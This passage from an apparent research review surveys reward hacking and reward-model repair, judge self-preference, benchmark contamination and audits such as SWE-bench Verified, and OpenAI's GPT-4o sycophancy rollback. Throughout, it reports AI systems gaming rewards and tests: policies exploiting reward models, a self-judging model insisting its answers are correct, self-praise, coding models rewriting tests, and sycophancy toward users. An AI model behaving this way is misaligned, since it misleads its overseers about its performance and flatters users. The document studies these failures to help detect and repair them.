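Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a repair that used labels partly produced by the faulty reward model. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model trained on about 30,000 examples based on psychologists' judgements. Over 200 training steps the reward kept rising, but the Qwen model's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The replies had become formulaic, and about 60% began with "Okay".

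The main remedy leaves the reward model unchanged. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of the policy's replies, looks for recurring faults that the reward model seems to favour, and writes a penalty for any new one it finds. A second model then checks every reply against the list of penalties. With this method, the policy's final benchmark score was 3.80. The model that looked for faults also graded the benchmark, which could have favoured this method, but two other graders gave similar results.

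Baldo and colleagues then used the list of habits to retrain the reward model. They added about 15,000 preference pairs to the original data. In each pair, the preferred reply showed none of the habits and had a high score from the old reward model, while the rejected reply showed at least one. They then trained a policy against the new reward model.

The policy also exploited the retrained reward model. Its benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the habits it developed were mostly different from those on the first list. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on test data (78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after), so the developers could not have learned from this test that the weaknesses had changed.

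The old reward model selected the good replies in the new pairs, and a language model applied the list of habits. No psychologist judged the pairs. These labels could teach the new reward model to reject the listed habits, but not a fault that the old one scored highly and the list omitted. The source of the labels may not explain the whole difference from Wolf and colleagues' results, because Baldo and colleagues also retrained only once, not over several rounds, and used a much larger policy on a different task.

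A reward model can also improve by learning from its own scores. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the policy wrote several answers to each prompt and the reward model scored them. Answers that scored well above the expected score for that prompt counted as good, and those well below it as bad. The reward model was then trained to widen the gap between the scores of good and bad answers. This training used no outside labels and raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. A policy trained with the improved reward model won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, up from 51.7%.

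This is evidence that retraining on a model's own labels does not always cause damage. But the method reinforces preferences the reward model already has, so it should help where those preferences are mostly right and could strengthen an error the reward model makes confidently. The six benchmarks use fixed answers, as did the test that failed to distinguish Baldo and colleagues' two reward models.

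### Testing a repaired reward on new policies

Even with sound labels, a repaired reward function may work only for the policy used in the repair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested this in simulations where the true reward was known, starting from hand-written rewards with serious faults. In one task, a controller gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The faulty reward prioritises low treatment costs, so the policy sacrifices the patient's health.

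Their method keeps the faulty reward and adds a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat r=r_{\text{proxy}}+g.$$

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few experts. A noisy version of the true reward determines which behaviour counts as better. Where the original reward gives the same ranking, the method keeps $g$ close to zero. Where it disagrees, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse behaviour, because most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high for bad behaviour.

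In all four tasks, the repaired rewards matched or beat those from the other methods tested. Earlier research had found that a reward learned alongside one policy can fail to train another, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the repaired rewards for traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin. The new policies were close to optimal in all three tasks. When training continued for longer than it had during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

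The insulin reward was therefore reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation pressure. A team that tested it at the original training length would have concluded that the repair had worked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. They also found that doubling the label noise made the method less effective in a simple grid world. They did not test labels with a systematic bias, the kind of error a damaged labeller would introduce.

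### Fixing one bias and strengthening another

Developers often repair a reward model by removing one known bias at a time. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found biases involving the style of particular models and the order of answers.

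Removing one bias can lead the policy to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a public reward model and subtracted up to 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four random seeds per setting.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
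| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty made answers shorter, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so reinforcement learning alone was not the cause. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, which the penalty discourages, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a team that checked only length and MMLU would have missed the problem.

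Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by what happens to the true reward and to other unwanted features of the trained policy's answers:

| | Other features unchanged | Another feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| **True reward rises** | Successful repair | Improvement with a side effect |
| **True reward falls** | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish these four outcomes, even if the team knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The proof keeps the reward model, the repair and the test answers the same, and changes only the policy's starting point. Any test that depends only on the test answers and their scores must then give the same result in all four cases. But under the KL penalty, the best policy for a reward $r$ is

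$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which depends on the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting models that lead to the four different outcomes. The argument resembles Everitt and colleagues' two worlds with identical rewards, except that here the test can include the true rewards and still fail, because it contains the wrong answers.

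A team can distinguish the outcomes by training a policy with and without the repair, then measuring the true reward and the other features on each policy's own answers. This requires a reference measurement of the true reward, and it can rule out substitution only for the features the team measures. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published repair methods came with all the evidence needed. Twelve improved the trained policy, but their developers did not report enough about other features to rule out side effects.

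A repair can also look successful because of how a team averages the results. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction for length bias that cut the average correlation between reward and length across a set of answers from 0.32 to 0.04. When they compared answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter ones higher, and in three of these the correlation was stronger than before the correction. A policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the overall correlation is a poor guide to what it will learn.

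### Models that grade their own answers

Some methods use no separate labeller. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics by having it judge its own solutions. The reward for each solution increased with the probability the model gave to answering "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in training with the true answers.

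When Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and insist that this answer was the only logical conclusion. Adding three other language models as judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answer to 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and even 1% prevented most of the loss.

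The judge may have changed little. In shorter runs, using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge worked about as well as using one that changed with the policy. The collapse may therefore have come mainly from a weakness the judge had from the start, which the policy learned to exploit. If the other judges had the same weakness, that would also explain why they failed to prevent the collapse.

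*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a model that learned to predict how software environments respond to an agent. The model raised its scores by adding self-praise to its predictions. Its developers based part of the reward on fixed rules that check whether a prediction is correct, and praise cannot influence these rules.

A model can also reward itself for giving its own most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this training eventually makes the model give that answer every time. Suppose a model answers 14 in 60% of attempts and 15 in 40%. Training will push 14 towards 100%. If the right answer is 15, accuracy falls from 40% to zero while agreement among the model's answers rises to 100%.

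### Judges that favour their relatives

Language models used as judges also tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models, a bias that *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls *self-preference*. This preference is sometimes justified, because the model's own answer may be better, so *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) uses judges from several other model families to separate justified from unjustified cases. Self-preference persists even when the judge is not told who wrote each answer. Adjusting the judge's internal activations reversed up to 97% of the unjustified choices, though the other judges that determined which choices were unjustified could share errors.

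The bias can extend to models trained on the judge's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of smaller "student" models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students' answers against each other.

Li and colleagues measured how much more often each judge favoured its own student than the other judge did. If each of two judges gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other's student 40%, the score is 20%. With Mistral-7B as the student and pairs of judges from the GPT and Gemini families, the scores depended on how closely each judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

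| Writer of the student's training data | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It also depended on the training method. When the students learned from the large models' choices between pairs of answers, instead of imitating their answers, the first score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%.

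The student in the second row of the table was never trained on the judge's own answers. It learned from another small model that had been trained on them, and the judge still favoured it almost as strongly. So even if a team replaces the model that writes its training data, the judge could still favour the student.

Unlike a policy that learns to exploit its reward model, the students were not trained to raise the judge's score. But training still gave their answers features that the judge overrates. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style or formatting, the bias fell by up to about half for the pairs of judges that had shown it most strongly.

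The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so they cannot be relied on to flag them. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time. Li and colleagues separately compared GPT-4's judgements with human choices, measuring how much more often it wrongly favoured models trained on its outputs than wrongly rejected them. Changing GPT-4's instructions did not reduce this gap, which went from 17.8 to 18.3 points. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3.

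## Test sets that have leaked into training

*Contamination* means that a test's questions or answers have entered a model's training data. The model's score can then mislead because it partly reflects memory. This can happen even when the test has a fixed answer key, and so no judge whose preferences could favour one model over another.

Test questions most often leak into training through web text. Coding benchmarks also often take their tasks from open-source repositories that model developers train on because the code is useful. A developer can also add test questions on purpose. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) showed that small models trained on public test sets can score well on HELM, a well-known leaderboard, without gaining skills that carry over to other tests.

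Repeated selection can inflate a score even if no test question enters the training data. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions and keeps the best. If every version has a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent, the winner will score about 73.6% by luck alone. Its expected score on a new test is still 70%.

### Models that recite the test

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks in four public *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not yet trained as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although the input contained none of them. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval together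 with their reference solutions, and copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

Qin and colleagues then rescored the models, marking every reproduced question wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four models to last. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. The lower figure does not measure ERNIE's true ability, because the model could probably have solved some of the questions it had memorised, and it may have memorised others that it did not recite.

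### What remains when the effort stops

After developers stop trying to score well on a benchmark, copies of the test remain online, and a model that has memorised the answers retains them and passes them on to models built from it. Developers can filter the next model's training data to keep the answers out, but filters mostly search for the test's own wording. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an assistant, takes about 20 eight-word phrases from each test question and removes any training example that contains at least half of them. For maths and science tests, its developers also searched for examples with a similar meaning and checked the closest ones by hand. They consider large-scale contamination very unlikely but acknowledge that these filters can't rule out every leak.

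Leaked knowledge can also affect how a model works on a task. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for writing a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, it included the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though the task did not mention them. It stated apparent hidden rules while solving nine of 63 tasks from the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with one for its predecessor. In the earlier audit that Qin and colleagues were replicating, researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, but the model tested kept applying that rule.

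### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a change. The changed code must pass tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, audited it in February 2026, and described the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

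The company reviewed 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%).** These required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentioned, so solutions that used another name failed.
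- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%).** These checked for work the task did not ask for. In one case, the description covered one fault but the tests covered three.
- **Other flaws (5.1%).**

These percentages apply only to tasks that o3 found difficult. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge and all the other tasks were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%.

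OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a recollection that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, a fact found in Django's release notes. A filter that searches for the wording of test questions could easily miss release notes.

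To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked whether it had done so in the strongest cases. The audit shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many.

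*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common such recall is. Experts revealed each task's description to a model piece by piece and noted when the model supplied details it had not yet been shown. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the repair or the tests on more than 18%.

Models may be guessing some of the answers they seem to recall. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% elsewhere. Only the difference between these rates suggests that the models remember the benchmark.

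### Flawed tests can hide leaked answers

Flawed tests lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, so the two errors can cancel. Suppose a model can truly solve 70 of 100 tasks. Flawed tests reject 10 of its correct solutions, but leaked answers let it pass 10 tasks it could not otherwise solve, so it still scores the correct 70 by accident. The score would rise to 80 if the team repaired only the tests, or fall to 60 if it removed only the effect of the leak.

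The flawed tests are a bias present from the start, while the leak is corruption, because training on the answers created the error. The two interact, since a model trained on the original repair can supply the function name that a narrow test expects. OpenAI found evidence that models trained on a problem were more likely to pass for this reason. A leak can therefore help most on the tasks with the worst tests, and scores can keep rising as models train on more of the benchmark, even if their programming does not improve.

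OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Anthropic kept using it for Claude Opus 4.7 but, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), excluded tasks that showed signs of memorisation from its headline results. The accuracy of this correction depends on how well the method identifies memorised tasks.

Another approach is to disguise the tasks. Chen and colleagues reworded the fault reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near each fault without changing the code's behaviour. Four models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The disguise did not lower success on tasks created after the models' release, though the models needed more work to solve them. This suggests the models had relied on familiar features of the original code, and that the disguise itself did not make tasks much harder to solve.

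Some of that familiarity is legitimate, because a model that knows how Django is organised would also do better at real work on Django. The drop therefore shows how much the scores depend on knowing these projects, without isolating the part of each score that comes from memorised answers.

### Detection weakens while the advantage remains

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how further training on clean data affects a contaminated model's inflated score and the evidence of the leak. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to imitate step-by-step solutions. One copy's training data included half the questions from six maths and science benchmarks, with solutions written by a stronger model. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning on clean data.

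Wang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector ranks a question the model was trained on as more suspicious than one it wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows two of the ten detectors they tested. *Loss* uses how confidently the model produces its answers, and *LiRA* also compares the model with a reference model.

| | Before clean reinforcement learning | After |
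|---|---|---|
| Contaminated model's average score | 47.23% | 45.55% |
| Uncontaminated model's average score | 38.41% | 40.53% |
| Difference | 8.82 points | 5.02 points |
| AUROC of LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| AUROC of Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 |

More than half of the advantage survived. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell only from 7.4 to 6.3 points. Detection became harder because the model grew more confident about questions it had not seen, so confidence no longer distinguished them well from leaked ones. After a longer run of 156 steps, Loss and similar detectors performed close to chance. A team that relied on them could conclude that the leak had faded even though the score was still inflated.

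In a separate experiment, the leaked questions were added at the end of training, to models that already reasoned at length. Most detectors did little better than chance on these models from the start. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models use the leaked solutions to learn ways of reasoning that also help on similar questions, rather than memorising the text. If so, part of the higher score may reflect real learning, and the detectors rely on the wrong sign of leakage.

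Outsiders have even less evidence, because they usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data or internal probabilities. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes an audit that uses only models' replies, and calls its results for commercial models exploratory because nobody outside the companies knows the right answer. The method was unreliable for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text. *SWE Atlas* instead compares agents' successful code changes with the reference solutions. It found that they differed too much on its own tasks for word-for-word copying, but notes that this doesn't rule out contamination.

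### When models forget a leaked test

The best evidence that the effect of a leak can fade comes from Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*. They inserted benchmark questions into the training data of a model with 124 million parameters, repeating some of them 144 times. They then trained the model on about 12 billion more tokens of clean text, five times what it needs under the *Chinchilla* rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. After that, the model was no more accurate on the leaked questions than on questions it had never seen.

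A larger model, OLMo-7B, also lost most of the accuracy it gained from leaked test questions. Training on four copies of each question from four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. Bordt and colleagues then continued training for 13% of the time remaining in the model's original schedule, and 87% of the gain disappeared. Accuracy returned to its uncontaminated level on two benchmarks but was still inflated by about 2 points on the other two.

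Part of the explanation is *weight decay*, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the decay setting, the share of an update from step $t_1$ that directly remains at step $t_2$ is

$$w=\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda).$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, forgetting was faster than this formula predicts. Using the formula, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data by the end of training. By the same reasoning, a model is less likely to have forgotten test questions that leak in near the end.

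Forgetting also depended on training on new text. When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its advantage on the leaked questions stopped shrinking before reaching zero. Leaked questions spread throughout training had a stronger effect than those concentrated near the beginning or the end.

Later experiments mostly support the result. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the test and again found forgetting, although questions repeated 144 times kept a statistically significant advantage. The paper suggests that the groups of questions may have differed in difficulty. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) extended the work to tests where a model must write out a solution. They trained models of up to 344 million parameters with between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. More fresh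 text weakened the effect of the leak.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the gain came entirely from memorisation. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones. At 1,000 copies, adding randomness to each word choice cut the score to about a fortieth of its previous value, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution.

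A model may still remember leaked test questions after its score has returned to normal. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (programming), into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end of the run, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both on separate practice problems for the same tests, with no leaked questions. In nearly every case the contaminated models pulled ahead again by more than 2 points, and in one by 4.

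After the models were trained to imitate worked solutions, the advantage came back only on the leaked tests, so those scores were inflated. After reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on similar tests that had not leaked, which suggests that the leaked problems had taught the models something useful.

This resembles the coding model that Beigi and colleagues repaired, which seemed honest until brief training revived its old exploits. Kocyigit and Yildirim's evidence is more limited, since their models had at most 4 billion parameters and their error bars exclude variation between training runs. Fine-tuning does not always revive a leak. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned heavily contaminated models on MATH's practice problems, the models got worse at predicting the leaked solutions. Those models were much smaller, and the leak had been present throughout their training.

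Together, these experiments suggest that a leak fades if it enters early and in few copies, and if a large amount of new text follows. It is more likely to last if it enters during fine-tuning, when relatively little training remains, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. To find out whether a leak still matters, a developer should test the finished model, because a score that is clean before fine-tuning may not stay clean.

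### Years of reusing the same test

Repeated selection has done less harm than many researchers feared, at least in image recognition. By 2019, researchers had spent about a decade tuning models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3–15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11–14 on ImageNet.

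This looks like the effect of too much tuning, but there are other possible causes. Let $L_S$ be a model's error rate on the old test and $L_{S'}$ its error rate on the new one. Let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be its error rates on the whole populations of images from which the two tests came. Then

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}).$$

The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, the part due to tuning on the old test. The second measures whether the new images are harder in general. The third is random sampling error, which was too small to explain the fall.

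Recht and colleagues separated tuning from difficulty by comparing many models. If tuning had caused the fall, newer models should have gained less on the new test than on the old one, since they came after more rounds of tuning. They gained more. On CIFAR-10, the fitted relationship was

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.69\times\text{old accuracy}-72.7\%.$$

An improvement from 90% to 95% on the old test corresponds to one from about 79% to 88% on the new test. On ImageNet, each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. On both benchmarks, the models' ranking hardly changed between the old and new tests.

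Slightly harder images are the more likely explanation. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how often human labellers had agreed that an image showed its category. Average accuracy varied by 14 points between the versions, and on the one with the most agreement it was 2 points higher than on the original test. They could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would make the scores too high but leave the ranking correct.

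*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that the damage was limited partly because the models resembled each other. In the example of 100 versions, luck added 3.6 points because the versions' errors were independent. If the versions make mostly the same mistakes, their scores differ less by chance, so luck raises the best score less. The paper also mentions that a new test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed no overfitting.

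A newer comparison in coding is less reassuring. Qin and colleagues tested two models on 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on altered versions of the same tasks from MaxxBench. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5, whereas Recht and colleagues found that leads grew. But two models and 89 tasks are too few to establish a trend, and the scores may have fallen only because the altered tasks are harder.

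The image results should hold where developers learn only their score from a test. CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 images in ten categories, so one score reveals at most about 13 bits of information, as much as the labels of four images. A leaked answer key gives a model all 10,000 labels. The image results therefore offer no reassurance about a benchmark whose answers are in the training data, where even the ranking can change, as it did for ERNIE.

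## Fresh raters and checkpoint resets

Nobody can recall a leaked test from the web, but a developer can hire new raters or restore a saved copy of the policy within days. Returning to a saved copy and training on from there is a *checkpoint reset*. *Fresh raters* are people who have not worked with the policy they are judging. Each repair clears some of the places where damage can sit and leaves the others as they were:

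| Where the damage sits | Do fresh raters remove it? | Does a checkpoint reset remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' changed judgement | Yes | No |
| The policy's skill at misleading raters | No | Yes, if the checkpoint is old enough |
| False labels in the preference data | No | No |
| Altered grading code | No | Only if developers restore the code too |
| Users' changed habits and tastes | No | No |

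The raters in Wen and colleagues' study were fresh in the sense that they had played no part in training the policy, but its wrong answers still misled them.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI publicly reset a model to an earlier checkpoint in April 2025, when it withdrew the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. According to the longer of OpenAI's two accounts, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

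OpenAI had launched the update, with its new reward based on users' thumbs ratings, because offline tests and a user trial went well, despite some expert testers' unease. Sycophancy was not on the testers' list of things to check, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style. The people in the trial were fresh raters, and they missed the sycophancy because it was pleasant. They had not had time to get used to the update, so long exposure can't explain why they approved.

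The rollback restored the earlier weights. It presumably also removed the update's improvements, which were meant to help the model use memory and more recent data.

Restoring the earlier model did not change the reward, so if OpenAI had trained it on the same mixture of signals, it could have become sycophantic again. The company still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its shorter account, OpenAI said it was revising its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction would carry much more weight.

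The tests that had missed the problem had to be fixed separately. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, let some users try updates early and comment directly, and treat personality or honesty problems as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. These changes matter more for the next update than the rollback does because they affect which problems the company can detect.

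The restored model was also sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024. A rollback returns a model to its earlier level of sycophancy, which may still be too high.

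There is little public evidence that the rollback worked. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but neither account gives a rate of sycophancy before or after. CNN (2025) reported that a journalist asked ChatGPT after the rollback whether she was a god, and it replied that there is no evidence that any human is a literal deity. This one exchange is weak evidence of a change because the withdrawn version might also have given a sensible answer.

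The Sunday-night change to the system prompt was a different kind of repair because it left the weights unchanged. *FIGS* (2026) tested a similar approach by comparing eight recent models with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. The instruction cut sycophantic failures in Gemini 3.8 Flash from 64.4% to 7.4%, but it raised the rate of the opposite failure, being too cold, from 5.5% to 41.8%. A team that measured only sycophancy would have missed that increase.

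Users may also have changed. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a model they were attached to (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). Most of that attachment must have formed with other versions of GPT-4o, since the withdrawn update lasted only days. But it still matters to developers who train on users' ratings, because people who miss a warm model may rate a more honest one lower. Sycophancy may also persist through stored memories. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse, and restoring old weights does not by itself delete what the chatbot has stored about a user.

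### Repairing the gauge before retraining the policy

A clean policy trained on the same corrupted measurement channel gets the same rewards for the same faults. Wu and Tang's coding models started each run without the habit of rewriting tests, and they acquired it in all five runs. Resetting them with the loophole still open would probably have delayed the habit's return by a few dozen training steps.

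Stored data can have the same effect as an unrepaired gauge. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for encouraging an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to other answers to the same problem. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit also spread to answers written without the personality.

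OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. It had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples of goblin mentions. The case does not show how much of the increase came from those examples, because the faulty reward may still have been in use when training began. OpenAI eventually both removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of the training data.

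These cases suggest an order for repairing a system trained on human ratings:

1. Stop training and restore a policy from before the damage.
2. Repair the graders and bring in fresh raters.
3. Relabel or discard the comparisons that people made while the damage was building up, and retrain the reward model.
4. Resume training.

Restoring the policy should come before hiring new raters. Vicente and Matute's participants picked up an AI's mistakes from 60 images, so raters who spend their first several weeks on the damaged policy's answers may learn to make the same mistakes as the people they replaced.

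Raters who relabel old data should not see their earlier choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), an experimenter secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Asking raters to confirm their old choices would therefore be a poor way to find bad labels. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be corrupted to halve the reward signal, which suggests that a few bad ones do limited harm. But the models' accuracy on pairs of answers, which is the usual test, hardly changed, so a team could not rely on it to decide whether its old data were clean enough to keep.

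### Separating the policy from the raters

Before choosing a repair, a team can find out whether the policy, the raters or both have changed. It asks experienced raters and fresh raters to judge the same stored answers, some from the current policy and some from a checkpoint saved before hard training. The team shuffles the answers and doesn't tell the raters which version wrote them.

Some of the questions need known answers, because otherwise a higher approval rate for the current policy could mean either that it misleads people or that it has improved. It also helps to compare the two versions on questions that both got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, because an improved policy's remaining mistakes may be on harder questions.

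The percentages below are invented. They give the share of wrong answers that raters approve.

| What has changed | Earlier checkpoint, fresh raters | Earlier checkpoint, experienced raters | Current policy, fresh raters | Current policy, experienced raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the policy | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Only the raters | 20% | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| Both, separately | 20% | 35% | 40% | 55% |
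| Raters have learned to accept this policy's mistakes | 20% | 20% | 20% | 45% |

If the policy is the cause, its answers mislead fresh and experienced raters equally. If the raters are the cause, the experienced ones approve more wrong answers from both versions of the policy. When both have changed, the effects add up, with 20 points coming from the policy and 15 from the raters.

The two middle columns also give the predicted effect of each repair alone. In the row where both the raters and the policy have changed, replacing the raters would cut the error rate from 55% to 40%, and resetting the policy would cut it to 35%. Doing both would return it to the original 20%.

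In the last row, the raters would still accept the same kind of mistake after a reset, so the error would return if a later policy began making it. This is easy to miss because the reset would bring the rate back to 20%, which would look like a full repair.

With 200 wrong answers in each cell, the difference between two cells has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Identifying the pattern in the last row takes all four cells, which raises the margin to about 12 points. These figures assume that every judgement is independent. If each group has only three raters, one unusually lenient rater could make it look as if the whole group had changed.

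The set also needs a sensible mix of right and wrong answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a judge who accepts most answers can appear accurate when most answers are correct. A rater who approves every answer in a set that is 90% correct will be right 90% of the time but catch no mistakes.

Fresh raters lack practice, which could hide the damage. If inexperience makes them approve 35% of wrong answers too, the two groups will look the same. The team can reduce this problem by giving fresh raters the same training as the experienced group, using answers from an unrelated source.

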